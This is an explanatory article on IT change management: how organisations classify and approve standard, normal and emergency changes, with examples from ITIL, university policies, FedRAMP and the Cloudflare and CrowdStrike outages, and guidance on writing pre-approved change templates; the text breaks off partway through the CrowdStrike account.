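# Pre-approved standard changes and change advisory boards in IT change management

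## What counts as a change, and who authorises it

IT change management is how organisations decide which changes to their live computer systems may go ahead, when, and on whose authority. Most organisations that practise it sort changes into three types. They approve routine changes in advance as a class, review riskier ones individually, and keep a fast route for emergencies.

Suppose a team runs the ordering system of an online shop. On Monday an engineer adds a firewall rule so that a new warehouse scanner can reach the stock server. The team has added hundreds of such rules by the same written procedure, and she doesn't ask for permission. On Wednesday night, after six weeks of testing and formal approval to do the work in that window, the team replaces the database engine that the whole shop runs on. On Friday a server fails during trading hours. The on-call engineer rebuilds it from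 a backup after a two-minute call to the operations manager, and writes up the work that afternoon.

The firewall rule is a standard change, a low-risk, well-understood and documented type of change that the organisation authorises in advance, so individual instances need no new approval. The database replacement is a normal change, which the organisation assesses, authorises and schedules individually. Rebuilding the server is an emergency change, which cannot wait, so it gets a shortened review beforehand and the rest of the paperwork is done afterwards. These labels depend more on the circumstances than on the technology. A firewall rule that opened the customer database to the whole internet would be a normal change, even if it took only one line of configuration.

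### From request to closure

All three jobs touched a production system, meaning a live system that real users or other live systems depend on. They were also changes as defined by ITIL, a widely adopted body of guidance on running IT services. AWS's *Change enablement in ITIL®4* quotes the fourth version's definition of a change as the addition, modification or removal of anything that could affect services, directly or indirectly. The *Glossary* of CERN, the European physics laboratory, reproduces definitions from ITIL's third version and includes processes and documentation in the scope, so an edit to the recovery manual counts too.

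An earlier definition was narrower. *Glossar Service Management*, which is based on an older edition of ITIL, limited changes to hardware, software or documentation that was already "approved, supported or baselined". That excluded work on a server that nobody had approved, supported or registered. The present definition includes such work if it could affect a service. Neither definition sets a minimum size for a change.

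The database replacement shows the full path a change can take. ITIL v5 Compass' *Change Enablement*, an unofficial summary of the newest version of ITIL, lists the steps as registration, assessment, authorisation, planning, control of the work, and review and closure. The team starts with a request for change, describing the proposed work. The request opens a change record, which documents what the team altered and why, which systems the work affected, who agreed to it and how it went. Somebody then assesses the risk, the people needed and the dependencies, and might find that the payment system reads the same tables. A change authority decides whether the work may proceed.

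Planning covers the steps, the timing and the back-out plan, which sets out how to return the system to its earlier state if the change fails. *ITIL® glossary and abbreviations* (Hanna and Rance, 2011) defines backing out as restoring a service to a previous baseline, which is a snapshot used as a reference point. A team that took no snapshot before the migration therefore has very little to go back to. Orders that customers place after a database switch exist only in the new engine, so the back-out plan has to provide for copying them back to the old one or set a time after which going back means losing them.

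The date goes on the change schedule, a calendar of planned and past changes. The University of Houston's *IT Change Management Committee (CMC): Glossary* describes a "Forward Schedule of Changes" that lists every request and its proposed date. Past changes are useful for tracing faults. If orders start failing on Thursday morning, it makes sense to check what the team changed on Wednesday night.

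A change authority is the person, group or automated check entitled to authorise a given type of change. *Change Enablement in ITIL 4*, from the industry analyst firm ITSM.tools, gives several examples: a delegated team, colleagues who review each other's work, an automated approval in the pipeline that tests and releases software, and business stakeholders where the risk is high. In the shop's week, the change authority for the rebuilt server was the operations manager, who approved it by telephone. Nobody approved Monday's firewall rule individually, but its change authority had approved a change template for rules of that kind, perhaps a year earlier. A change template sets out the written procedure, limits and conditions under which staff may carry out a standard change.

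For the database, the authority might be a service manager or a change advisory board (CAB), a group that assesses, schedules and advises on changes and in many organisations approves them. Its members usually come from across the IT department, from the business and from suppliers. In emergencies, a smaller subgroup called the emergency CAB takes charge, according to *Change Advisory Board in ITIL*, a guide from the consultancy Advisera.

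### How advice turned into permission

Defence engineering had similar boards before commercial computing did. People who built aircraft and missiles needed every drawing, part and manual to match, so a configuration control board approved or rejected proposed alterations. QATestLab (2011), a software-testing company, defines such a board as the people who assess proposed changes to configuration items (the components under control) and approve or disapprove them.

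ITIL began inside the British government in the 1980s. Ownership passed from a state computing agency, the CCTA, to the Office of Government Commerce and in 2010 to the Cabinet Office; the examining company PeopleCert now runs it. ITIL's change advisory board (CAB) gave advice but did not make the decision. In the older glossary, the CAB is a group of people who can give expert advice, and in CERN's copy of the version 3 wording it "advises the Change Manager" on assessing, prioritising and scheduling changes.

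In many organisations, the advisory board began approving changes instead of only advising on them. Karu (2023), a member of the team that revised the ITIL practices, complains in *ITIL 4 Practitioner* that the board was "often sadly and wrongly morphed into a Change Approval Board". *Breaking the Change Management Barrier* (Forrester, Groll and colleagues, 2021) describes the same shift in enterprises that set up boards to weigh unusual changes. As the process became entrenched, the boards came to decide most or all requests, and the paperwork for each request grew. Both accounts come from practitioners who want lighter processes, and neither estimates how common the shift was.

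Institutions define the change advisory board's role differently. The University of Houston's board meets weekly and approves changes of medium to high priority, risk or impact. Carleton University's *Change Advisory Board (CAB)* describes a group of IT managers who approve the scheduling of changes to production systems. Metro State's *Change Enablement* is closer to ITIL. The board may offer expert advice on high-impact changes, but a designated change authority decides.

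A change advisory board's advice soon works as permission, because a manager who overrules a panel of senior colleagues and then suffers an outage will have a hard time explaining it. Auditors also look for a name and a date against each change, and the minutes of a weekly meeting supply both. In a comment under the post by Forrester and colleagues, a reader from a large state government department described having to add two items to a drop-down list on a web page. Taking the change to the board required a proposal, an analysis of effects on every other system and a recovery plan. It also delayed the fix by a week, during which users wrote their entries on paper or in spreadsheets. This is only one man's account, but it shows what can happen when the definition of a change has no minimum size and every change goes to the same board.

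Part of ITIL's response was to rename the practice. It was called "change management" up to the 2011 edition of version 3, and "change control" in the first book of ITIL 4, in 2019. The industry disliked that name, so it soon became "change enablement". Karu explains "change enablement" as a shift from preventing changes to supporting them. The shift was smaller than the names suggest, because the objective in version 3 was already "to enable beneficial Changes to be made, with minimum disruption to IT Services."

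The role of change authority probably mattered more in practice. According to ITSM.tools, a common misconception under version 3 was that every change had to go to the CAB, and ITIL 4 responded by spreading the power to authorise changes. Version 3 itself did not require every change to go to the CAB. The glossary that CERN copied describes a "change model", a repeatable way of handling one category of change, and its simplest example is a password reset that needs no approval.

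### ITIL Version 5

PeopleCert announced the launch of ITIL Version 5 on 29 January 2026, according to the training firm ILX Group's *Introducing ITIL® (Version 5)* (2026). The change enablement practice is nearly unchanged from ITIL 4. Its definition, as reproduced in ITSM.tools' *ITIL (Version 5) Management Practices Explained*, has the same three activities (assessing risk, authorising changes and managing a change schedule) and the same aim, to "maximize the number of successful service and product changes".

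The aim is to increase the number of successful changes rather than the success rate, so an organisation that made ten times as many changes would do better by this standard even if a somewhat larger share of them failed. ITIL 4 balances this aim with four success factors, which Karu lists: making changes promptly and effectively, minimising their negative effects, satisfying stakeholders, and meeting governance and compliance requirements.

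The detailed guidance is in separate practice guides. Roman Jouravlev, an ITIL architect at PeopleCert, wrote in ITSM.tools' *ITIL (Version 5) Explained* that the ITIL 4 guides were unchanged at launch and would be updated in the second half of 2026. All the guides would get aligned terminology, and selected ones would get more on products and on "established AI use". PeopleCert's *Have questions about the new ITIL?* says the 34 practices remain "largely the same", but ITSM.tools' *ITIL (Version 5) Changes Explained* predicts that some guides will differ significantly.

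The software vendor BMC gives the ITIL 4 definition of a standard change as a low-risk, pre-authorised change that is well understood and fully documented and that staff can implement without further authorisation. The unofficial summary of Version 5 uses almost the same words. The ITIL 4 wording holds for now, as a revised guide to change enablement does not appear to have come out yet. PeopleCert is still settling the exam format for the training module that includes the practice, and plans to keep the ITIL 4 modules going until the end of 2027.

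There is less guidance on AI. ITIL v5 Compass expects the new guidance for change enablement to cover "AI risk assessment", but gives no details. *ITIL 5, AI, and the New Shape of Change Enablement* (Alstrom, 2026), an unofficial post on PeopleCert's community site, describes a small team whose AI assistant prompts it to think about risks, drafts a rollback checklist and writes the notice to users. The team still fills in the details and makes the change. ITIL 4 had already gone further with ordinary automation, allowing an automated check to act as change authority and a script to carry out a standard change unattended.

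### Why approval exists

Forrester and colleagues are impatient with boards, but they insist that organisations had reasons for the older practices. The most obvious is catching errors. An engineer who has spent six weeks planning a database replacement may no longer notice that the month-end report relies on a quirk of the old engine, but somebody from finance might. With a standard change, this check happens once, when the change authority examines the template, and it covers whatever the authority could foresee at the time.

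Approval also keeps changes from conflicting with each other. Suppose the network group plans to restart a switch on the same Wednesday night. Each job is sound on its own, but if orders stop at two in the morning, neither group can tell whose work to back out, and the database team may not be able to reach its own servers to try. Reviewing the two requests separately would not reveal this, so someone has to look at the whole schedule. Advance approval serves this purpose least well, because whoever approves a template cannot know what else will be happening when an engineer uses it.

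Separating the author of a change from its approver guards against conflicts of interest as well as ignorance. The author wants the change to go in, and may have a deadline or, rarely, a dishonest motive. A programmer who can alter the accounting system without a second person knowing can alter the accounts. This is one reason the practice has legal weight. Forrester and colleagues list the American Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the payment card industry's standards and the Food and Drug Administration among the sources of pressure, and note that executives, compliance officers and auditors can be personally accountable for failures to comply. A standard change preserves this separation only if different people write and approve its template.

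Finally, approval leaves a record. An auditor who arrives in March can pick a sample of October's changes to the live system and check who authorised each one. The Institute of Internal Auditors' guidance, *IT Change Management, 4th Edition* (2026), comes with walkthrough questions for examining these controls. Engineers need the record at least as much, usually during an outage. Monday's firewall rule needed no meeting or signature, but if nobody recorded it, the next person to find the opening cannot tell whether a colleague or an intruder made it.

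## Sorting a change as standard, normal or emergency

Before anyone reviews a change, somebody has to decide which type it is. That decision fixes how much review follows, and an engineer often makes it in a few seconds while filling in a form. It goes better as a sequence of questions:

1. Is it a change? Could it affect a service, directly or indirectly?
2. Is it urgent? Would waiting for ordinary review do more damage than a rushed change might?
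3. Does it match an existing change template exactly?
4. If not, how likely is it to fail, how far would a failure spread, and can the team undo it?

People tend to spend little time on whether something is a change, because the answer seems obvious. Installing new software is clearly a change, but editing a list of blocked addresses, giving a colleague access to a table or uploading next month's prices may not feel like one, though any of them can stop an online shop from taking orders. Wrongly deciding that something isn't a change is also the hardest mistake to catch, because the alteration is then never classified, recorded or reviewed.

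*What is IT change management*, a guide from Atlassian, which sells software for tracking changes, treats a change as an emergency when a long review would be more dangerous than acting fast. A missed deadline doesn't usually meet that test. Atlassian gives installing a security patch as an example of an emergency, which is right if attackers are already using the flaw, but teams install many patches on a regular schedule with no urgency. Some urgent changes don't need the emergency route either. Atlassian lists replacing a failing router with an identical working one as a standard change, which a team can make quickly if it has a template ready.

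A change must match a pre-approved template exactly to count as standard. If a firewall template covers one scanner reaching one server, a request to admit a range of addresses falls outside it, even though the engineer types nearly the same command.

The last question applies to the remaining changes, and its three parts can have different answers for the same change. A redesigned product page may well have faults, but they affect one page and the team can restore the old version in a minute. A script that deletes dormant customer accounts might work 99 times in 100, but on the hundredth run delete live accounts that the shop may not be able to rebuild. The answers determine who should review the change and how thoroughly. Atlassian suggests peer review and automated checks for a low-risk change to a website, and possibly a CAB for a move to a new data centre. Spread is often the easiest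 of the three to reduce, because a team can release to a few servers and wait before releasing to the rest.

### One university's risk matrix

Many organisations condense these estimates into a risk matrix, a grid that usually has the likelihood of harm on one side and its severity on the other. UNC's *ITS Unit*, the change standard of the University of North Carolina's central IT department, has no printed grid and no scores. It does define its types by two things, the effect on customers and services and how well staff understand the risk, so its definitions fit into one:

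| Effect on customers or services | Common task, risk well understood | Rarer task, risk less well understood |
|---|---|---|
| None, and no outage | Operational | (no type defined) |
| Low | Standard | (no type defined) |
| Medium to high | Normal | Normal |

Three jobs at the online shop would each be a different type of change. An engineer adds disk space to the stock server while it keeps running. She does this often and nobody notices, so at UNC it would be an operational change, a type that ITIL doesn't have. She also adds a firewall rule for another warehouse scanner. This is a standard change because the team knows the task well and a mistake would only stop one scanner from connecting. She then cuts the time the checkout waits for the payment provider from thirty seconds to ten. This takes the least typing of the three, but it is a normal change because nobody has changed that setting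 before, and on a busy Saturday a slow reply could make the shop cancel orders that customers have already paid for.

The grid doesn't help classify a low-impact job that nobody has done before, a case UNC's definitions don't cover. The cautious choice is to treat it as a normal change. The grid also leaves out reversibility, so adding disk space would go in the same cell whether or not the engineer could release it later.

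UNC defines an emergency by an actual or imminent interruption, not by its place on the grid. A member of the executive leadership team, such as the chief information officer, must endorse the change, so the shop's two-minute call to an operations manager would not have been enough there.

### FedRAMP's scheme for cloud providers

FedRAMP, the United States federal programme that certifies cloud services for government agencies, has published a much fuller scheme for classifying changes to a certified service. *Significant Change Notification* (2026) sets out the procedure, which is included in FedRAMP's Consolidated Rules for 2026, launched on 24 June 2026.

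The scheme replaces an older process, which FedRAMP's *Significant Changes* preserves for reference. Under that process, an agency official had to approve every significant change that wasn't routine, after an outside assessor had prepared a plan for testing it. In a draft standard of April 2025, FedRAMP called this a "devastating bottleneck" and argued that an agency which authorises a cloud service has already accepted that the provider will keep improving it. By February 2026, FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) had announced the wide release of an optional process in which providers notify agencies instead of asking for their approval. Providers could adopt the consolidated version from 4 July 2026, and those already certified must follow it from 1 January 2027, subject to grace periods. FedRAMP's *Changelog* (2026), which runs to 1 December, lists only one correction to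 it, for a typing error.

Under FedRAMP (2026), a provider first asks whether a change is significant, meaning "likely to substantively affect the security or privacy posture of a system," a definition taken from NIST, the federal standards body. If it is, the provider asks whether the change would move the whole service into a different certification class (the classes run from A, with minimal assurance, to D). If not, the provider checks whether it is a routine recurring change, and then whether it is transformative. Any remaining significant change is adaptive.

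| Type | Marks of the type | FedRAMP's own examples | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification class change | Likely to change the class of the entire service | Moving from Class B to Class C, or from D to C | Needs a new certification; notification alone is not enough |
| Routine recurring | Regular work in normal duties; no major effect on availability; no executive approval needed | Adding capacity, updating firewall rules, refreshing access tokens, routine patching | None |
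| Transformative | Brings substantive security risks that need assessment in depth | Replacing the infrastructure supplier, moving from virtual machines to containers, migrating a data centre | Initial plans 30 business days before the start and final plans 10 before; then within 5 of finishing and within 5 of completing verification |
| Adaptive | Not routine, but no substantive new risk; some careful planning | Upgrades with known breaking changes, unusually large feature releases, a like-for-like database swap that needs adjustments to security procedures | Within 10 business days after finishing |

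After a transformative change, the provider also has 30 business days (about six weeks) to publish updated user documentation. FedRAMP (2026) requires a new application to move up or down a class, and recommends at least 120 days' notice of a downgrade, counted in days rather than business days.

Adding a model to an already approved AI service is adaptive if it doesn't expose agency data to new services. A new AI capability that affects agency data in a different way, for example by training on it, is transformative.

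FedRAMP considers work to be done "regularly" only if the provider does it on a predictable, repeated basis, at set intervals and following a documented plan. Being small does not make a change routine. FedRAMP says most changes that don't happen regularly will be adaptive, and agencies hear about adaptive changes only after they are live.

This gives the provider a strong reason to call a change adaptive rather than transformative, because an adaptive change requires a notice two weeks afterwards, while a transformative one must wait six weeks to begin. In its April 2025 draft, FedRAMP told providers to choose the most impactful type that was likely to apply. The launched notification rules have no such tie-breaker, although they put the transformative test before the adaptive one. FedRAMP relies more on records. Each notification must explain the choice of type and name the approver, and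 providers must keep auditable records of how they evaluated changes. FedRAMP can bring back advance approval for a provider under a formal corrective action plan.

In an emergency or incident, a provider may make any significant change, even a transformative one, without first following the notification rules. It must still notify everyone concerned, supply all the usual material afterwards and complete the appropriate assessment.

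FedRAMP's categories don't exactly match ITIL's. Routine recurring changes resemble standard changes, and the other types are grades of normal change, but FedRAMP sorts mainly by effect on security. If the shop replaced its database engine with a similar enough one, the change might count as adaptive, even though a failure could stop all trading. A cloud provider, like the shop, therefore needs to sort changes separately by outage risk.

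### Calling a change standard because it looks like one

Teams probably mislabel changes most often by honest mistake, because the job looks like one they have done many times. The two jobs tend to share a command or a purpose, but the risk depends on what the command acts on and what surrounds it.

FedRAMP gives examples of similar changes that fall into different categories. Replacing a faulty component with a better version of the same thing is routine if the new one runs the same way and the provider's processes don't change. A like-for-like swap is adaptive if the provider has to adjust its security plan or procedures. Replacing every physical firewall to remove a vulnerability has the same purpose as a monthly patch, but FedRAMP says it is "obviously not regular or routine".

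Lists of examples can cause the same mistake, since an engineer may look for the entry closest to her own job and copy its label. In draft guidance of May 2025, FedRAMP warned providers not to use its examples as a checklist. The tests in that guidance are more reliable. The most useful one here is whether anything about the procedure has to change, in which case the template doesn't fit.

### Using the emergency route to skip the queue

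An engineer who misses this week's CAB meeting can wait seven days for the next one or classify the change as an emergency. The emergency route is attractive because the change gets close review only after it is live, when refusing it would mean undoing it. Doing this once may cause no harm, but if it becomes a habit, the riskiest way of making changes becomes the usual one, and the people who handle real emergencies have to sort through many false ones.

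Metro State lists a high percentage of emergency changes as a sign of poor change enablement and attributes it to poor planning. A slow board could also be the cause. To find out which, a manager would have to read the records and ask what would have happened if each change had waited for the next meeting.

UNC requires an executive to endorse emergency changes, which makes the emergency route embarrassing to misuse because the engineer has to explain the urgency to someone senior. But a real emergency at three in the morning has to wait until that person answers the phone. FedRAMP still requires full documentation afterwards, which removes part of the incentive to misuse the route without delaying anyone. Neither rule shortens the queue for ordinary changes, and if those take weeks to get through, people will keep looking for ways around it.

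### Leaving an alteration outside the definition of change

Some changes are never sorted as standard, normal or emergency because the organisation's controls don't cover them. Teams usually control changes to software but pay less attention to settings and data files, although a program's behaviour depends on them just as much.

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors, delivering pages and filtering out attacks. In late 2025 it had two large outages within three weeks, and both began with configuration changes. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) explains that the company released new software in stages, first to its own employees and then to growing percentages of customers, beginning with those on free plans. If monitoring found an anomaly at any stage, the system could undo the release automatically. Configuration changes went through a different system,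 which reached 90% of the network's servers within seconds. This system was deliberately fast because customers expect a new security rule to work at once.

The November outage involved a data file that lists the traits, or "features", a Cloudflare machine-learning model considers when it estimates whether a visitor is a bot. An automated job rebuilt this file every five minutes and sent it to every machine in the network. According to Cloudflare's post-mortem (2025), engineers changed the permissions in a database at 11:05 UTC on 18 November. This made an underlying database visible to the query that built the file, so the query began to return duplicate columns as well, and the file more than doubled in size. The program that read the file normally used about 60 features, and it failed when it received more than its limit of 200. Error pages began to appear on customers' sites soon afterwards,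 and most traffic didn't flow normally again until 14:30.

Cloudflare was applying the permissions change to its database one part at a time, so for a while each run of the job produced either a good file or a bad one, depending on which part answered the query. The network recovered and failed again, which led the engineers to suspect an attack. The gradual release did not protect the network because it covered the database but not the file. The job sent out a new file automatically every five minutes, so nobody had decided to release the one at 11:20. Each new file still met ITIL's definition of a change.

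On 5 December, Cloudflare was helping customers defend against a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. According to Cloudflare (2025), its engineers needed their firewall to inspect up to one megabyte of each request, instead of 128 kilobytes, and began releasing this change through the gradual system. During the rollout they noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size. They didn't need the tool then, and it had no effect on customers' traffic, so they switched it off through the configuration system, which had no gradual rollout. The setting reached the whole network within about a minute and triggered an error that had been in the older version of the software for years. Sites accounting for about 28% of the traffic Cloudflare handled returned errors for some 25 minutes, until the engineers reversed the setting.

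The same team made two related changes in one morning. It released one carefully, and the other failed. The judgement that the tool didn't affect customers was correct, but switching it off did affect them. The engineers used a "killswitch" for disabling firewall rules, following a well-defined standard procedure that had worked in earlier incidents. But they had never applied it to a rule that runs a further set of rules. Here too, the engineers relied on resemblance. A template that listed the kinds of rule it covered would have excluded this one.

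Cloudflare doesn't use ITIL's categories in either post-mortem, but it did call these alterations configuration changes. The gap was in its controls. In December, the company wrote that it had not applied its release method to configuration, and promised to do so. In a follow-up of 1 May 2026, Cloudflare (2026) reported that most of its internal configuration changes now roll out gradually, with health checks and automatic reversal, through a new system called Snapstone. Teams can put any configuration under this system, including a data file or a single switch. Cloudflare estimates that a repeat of the November fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system caught it.

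An organisation can also create this gap on purpose. UNC requires documentation for every change that isn't operational, so the disk space added to the stock server could go unrecorded. That sensibly saves effort for disk space, but it depends on the engineer being right that the change will have no effect, and Cloudflare's engineers believed the same about their testing tool. FedRAMP instead brought routine work into its evaluation requirement. Its 2025 draft did not count routine work as significant change, but its 2026 rules do. The rules exempt routine work from notification, but providers must still be able to show an auditor their evaluation of it.

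### Who does the sorting

The author of a change knows it best, but also has blind spots and an interest in its going ahead, so a separate approver is useful. FedRAMP now lets the provider, who is the author in this case, decide the type of change. Previously the provider and an agency official had to agree on it. The new arrangement is faster but gives up an independent opinion, since an outside assessor's review of a transformative change is now only recommended, and only for cases that need human judgement. Records help an auditor find a wrong label later, but by then the change has been live for months.

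A manager has less of a stake in any one change and can see several teams' work. At UNC, the change manager reviews proposals from both a technical and a business perspective. But managers mostly sort changes by their descriptions. A request reading "turn off internal test tool, no effect on customers" would have looked harmless to nearly anyone, and a manager with forty requests to review is unlikely to ask which kind of rule the tool used.

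An algorithm applies the same test to every request. Atlassian recommends using data on earlier changes and their success rates, and expects organisations to make a larger share of changes standard as they learn. But a good record only covers past uses. Cloudflare's killswitch had an excellent record before the outage on 5 December. At the Canadian telecoms operator Rogers, an algorithm lowered the risk rating of a network change because its earlier phases had gone well, and the next phase led to the national outage of July 2022. An algorithm also can't score a change that nobody has entered in the system.

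Cloudflare now uses an algorithm in a more limited way, with an AI code review that compares proposed code with the company's engineering rules. A person must do an extra review of any possible departure from them. If such a tool makes a mistake, it usually wastes some time or misses a warning, and the ordinary checks still apply. A tool that can lower a risk rating is more dangerous, because its mistakes remove checks. It seems sensible to let a change's author propose its type, let the software raise it but never lower it, and have a manager settle disagreements. Somebody should also review a sample of the changes that went through as standard, which is the board's job at UNC.

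## Turning a routine procedure into a pre-approved standard change

Most change templates start as a recurring normal change. The team makes the change several times under individual review, writes down the procedure and asks a change authority to approve that type of change as a class. Engineers then use the template while managers monitor the results. A template can lose its approval after a failure, and well-run organisations also give it an expiry date so that someone has to review it again.

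### Choosing a candidate

The natural time to spot a candidate is just after a normal change has gone well. Under the Louisiana Office of Technology Services' *Change Management Policy* (2020), when a low-risk normal change has gone well and is likely to recur, the service's owner or the group in charge considers whether to ask for a written procedure. Software can also find candidates. *Standard Change Candidates*, a product documentation page from the vendor Rezolve.ai, describes a tool that groups similar past changes, drafts a description of each group with AI and submits it to the change manager, who accepts, rejects or postpones it. The example settings, all of which customers can adjust, require at least 20 instances, no rollbacks or serious incidents in the past 12 months, and at least six months since the last incident.

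A template saves more time when the job comes up often. A job done twice a year rarely justifies one, and the engineers will have partly forgotten the procedure each time they need it.

### How many clean runs organisations ask for

The usual evidence for a template is a series of successful runs, each reviewed individually. The ITIL version 3 definitions summarised in IT Process Maps' *Change Management* give no required number of runs, so organisations have made their own rules.

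The clearest requirements are in the *Change Management Guide* from Travis County, Texas, which calls standard changes "routine". The guide requires written steps, a rollback procedure and alternative solutions, then three successful runs "using the documentation as written", and no failure since. The University of Texas at Austin's *Change Management FAQ* also requires three successful runs, which must be the three most recent. Miami University's *Request a "Change" Become a "Standard Change"* calls for a link to one successful normal change and documents showing that the job is repeatable and low-risk. EGI (2022), a European federation that provides computing to researchers, can also accept one success if the service's owner expects the job to recur and the CAB agrees.

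Other documents give no number. The *Change Management System Process Guide* (2016) from Virginia Commonwealth University's Technology Services has teams submit each candidate as a normal change first and propose it for a "whitelist". The University of Central Florida's *UCF IT Change Management Policy & Procedure* (2016) calls for a low probability of failure and a procedure "proven to be repeatable".

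| Organisation | Clean runs before approval | What happens after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Travis County | Three, and no failure since | The change loses its status if the engineer followed the procedure |
| University of Texas at Austin | The three most recent | The team reviews the unsuccessful run |
| Louisiana Office of Technology Services | Past success, no number | If the run caused an incident, the team must update the procedure and get it approved again |
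| VCU Technology Services | No number | The CAB decides whether the change stays on the list |
| University of Central Florida | No number | The CAB can make it a normal change if failure becomes routine |

The Florida rule may not have been applied in practice, since the 2018 revision of the policy also includes a note that standard changes were outside its scope at the time.

Under the Travis County rule, a run qualifies only if it follows the procedure as written. A team that has added two hundred firewall rules from memory has no qualifying runs, because nobody has tested a written procedure. The team has to write the procedure first and then follow it exactly three times, while each run still gets individual review.

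The value of three clean runs also depends on what counts as clean. The University of Texas at Austin marks a change unsuccessful if the team had to back it out, left it incomplete or overran the maintenance window. The University of Central Florida also requires the end user to confirm the result, and has a middle grade, "successful with issues", for a change that met its aims even though the engineer departed from the plan. Whoever records the result also has to apply the definition honestly. At VCU Technology Services, the person who requested the change marks it as succeeded or failed, and may well want the job on the whitelist.

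### What a clean record proves

Suppose that every run of a procedure fails with the same probability p, and that one run has no effect on the next. The chance of n clean runs in a row is then (1 − p)^n. A procedure that fails half the time has one chance in eight of getting through three runs, so three clean runs don't rule it out. The usual convention is to rule out any failure rate that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

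p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Clean runs, no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 186 | 1.6% |

The 63% figure is an upper bound on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. Most procedures with three clean runs probably fail far less often, but the evidence for that has to come from something other than those runs. Three clean runs are also a weak filter. If the online shop had forty candidate procedures that each failed one time in five, it should expect about twenty of them to complete three runs without a failure.

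The filter is weaker still if a team waits for a streak of successes. A procedure that fails half the time will produce three successes in a row after 14 runs on average, and a team that proposes it at that moment satisfies both Texan rules. Ignoring old failures is reasonable only if the team found the cause and rewrote the steps, so a proposal should list every earlier run, including failures.

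Lowering the bound to 1.6%, one industry estimate of how often changes cause incidents, takes 186 clean runs. At one run a week that is about three and a half years, by which time the firewall will have had several software upgrades and the earliest runs will no longer be evidence about the same job. Few templates would qualify under such a rule. The small numbers in the published rules make more sense as a first check, with the record continuing to build after approval. A procedure that fails one run in ten will, on average, have its first failure on the tenth run, and the change authority can then withdraw the template. Under this arrangement the organisation usually learns that a template is bad when a run fails, so a failure must do little damage.

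### What supports the approval when the record is short

A failure does little harm when the team can undo it quickly and it can't spread. Three clean runs may be enough for a rule that admits one scanner, because at worst a warehouse worker waits a few minutes while the engineer deletes the rule. Three are far too few for the script that deletes dormant customer accounts. The upper bound on the failure rate is 63% in both cases, but the shop might never recover the accounts.

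Simplicity also helps, because it lets a reviewer inspect the whole change. A firewall rule with a source, a destination and a port (the numbered channel on which a program listens) has limited effects, and someone who knows the network can check them all in a minute. A procedure of thirty steps across six servers has too many combinations to check by reading, so its approval depends far more on its track record.

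VCU Technology Services scores the risk of every change on eleven questions, with a maximum of 75 points. A team that has made similar changes more than ten times gets 3 points, and one that has done so fewer than three times gets 9. The number of steps and the worst-case time to back out also add 3 to 9 points each, and the reach of the affected system can add up to 12. Experience can shift the total by only six points, which seems about right because a short record is weak evidence.

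Automated checks strengthen the case for pre-approval by catching failures early. A program can reject a firewall rule that admits more than one address, and a test after the change can show within minutes that something has broken. A team could also automate repeated trials, adding and removing the rule on a test firewall two hundred times overnight. That would expose faults the test firewall shares with the live one, but not faults that depend on live traffic or on a value nobody thought to test.

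### Writing the template

Metro State's *Change Management* lists a defined trigger among the elements of a standard change. Virginia Tech asks for step-by-step instructions, a definition of who may carry them out, validation steps such as health checks, and a test of the procedure before anyone approves it. The IRS's *Change Management Policy* (2026) requires a validated way to roll back any change. A template also needs to state the systems in scope, the preconditions, the permitted range of every value the engineer can enter, and an expiry date.

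For the warehouse scanners, the template might look like this:

| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A request from the warehouse manager, with the asset number of a new or replacement scanner |
| System in scope | The firewall between the warehouse network and the server network, and no other |
| Source | One address from 10.20.30.10 to 10.20.30.250, which the address register already assigns to this scanner. No ranges or wildcards |
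| Destination | The stock server, 10.20.5.10 |
| Port | TCP 8443 |
| Action and position | Allow, with logging on, at the end of the "warehouse scanners" group of rules |
| Limit | Five rules a day. A sixth is a normal change |
| Preconditions | No open incident on the firewall or the stock server, no change freeze, and no other work on the firewall in the change schedule for the next hour |
| Who may run it | Network engineers who have run it once under supervision, but not the person who requested the scanner |
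| Owner and approver | The network team lead maintains it and the CAB approves it |
| Expiry | Twelve months after approval, or earlier if the shop replaces the firewall, moves to a new major version of its software or renumbers the warehouse network |

Steps and checks:

1. Create a change record from the template and enter the asset number and address.
2. Save a copy of the firewall's configuration.
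3. Run the proposed rule through the rule checker, which compares each value with the permitted ones. If any value falls outside them, stop and submit a normal change.
4. Add the rule.
5. Compare the configuration with the saved copy. They should differ by exactly one rule.
6. Look up an item on the new scanner, then on a scanner that was already working.
7. From the new scanner, try a different port on the stock server. The attempt should fail.
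8. Watch the stock server's error count for fifteen minutes, then close the record as successful.

If any check in steps 5 to 8 fails, the person making the change backs it out by deleting the new rule and comparing the configuration with the saved copy. If they still differ, that person restores the whole copy. They then test the older scanner again, close the record as failed and tell the team lead the same day. This should take under ten minutes.

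Step 7 is easy to leave out because the scanner works without it, but it is meant to catch a rule that allows too much, which nobody in the warehouse would complain about. The precondition about other work protects the back-out plan, since restoring the whole copy would also delete any rule a colleague had added in the meantime. The daily limit would stop a faulty script that kept adding scanners, but it doesn't limit the combined effect of several templates.

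Not every organisation would pre-approve this job. Boise State's *Change Management Procedures* gives network firewall changes as an example of work that gets additional checks. The shop's template is defensible mainly because it is narrow. It permits 241 possible source addresses, one destination and one port, so someone could test every permitted rule in an afternoon.

Software can enforce some of these limits by locking fields. According to Stanford University's *Completing Standard Change Template Proposal*, only the assigned group can use a template, and an engineer who uses it can edit the change plan but not the description or the answers to the risk questions. Some freedom is practical because the plan has to fit the particular server and time. But an engineer could also rewrite the steps and keep the risk rating the board gave the old ones. Locking the steps and leaving blanks for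 the values that vary would be safer.

### CrowdStrike and the field nobody had used

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent an update to computers running its Falcon sensor, a program that watches for attacks, and Windows machines that received it crashed. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) describes the release as "part of regular operations". The company doesn't use ITIL's categories, but the update closely resembled a standard change because it was of a familiar type, and engineers produced it by filling in a fixed set of fields and released it after an automated check.

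CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains what went wrong. The company releases new versions of the sensor software and, between them, sends out configuration data with new patterns of suspicious behaviour to look for. In February 2024 it added a form for describing attacks that abuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to pass data to one another. The form defined 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them.

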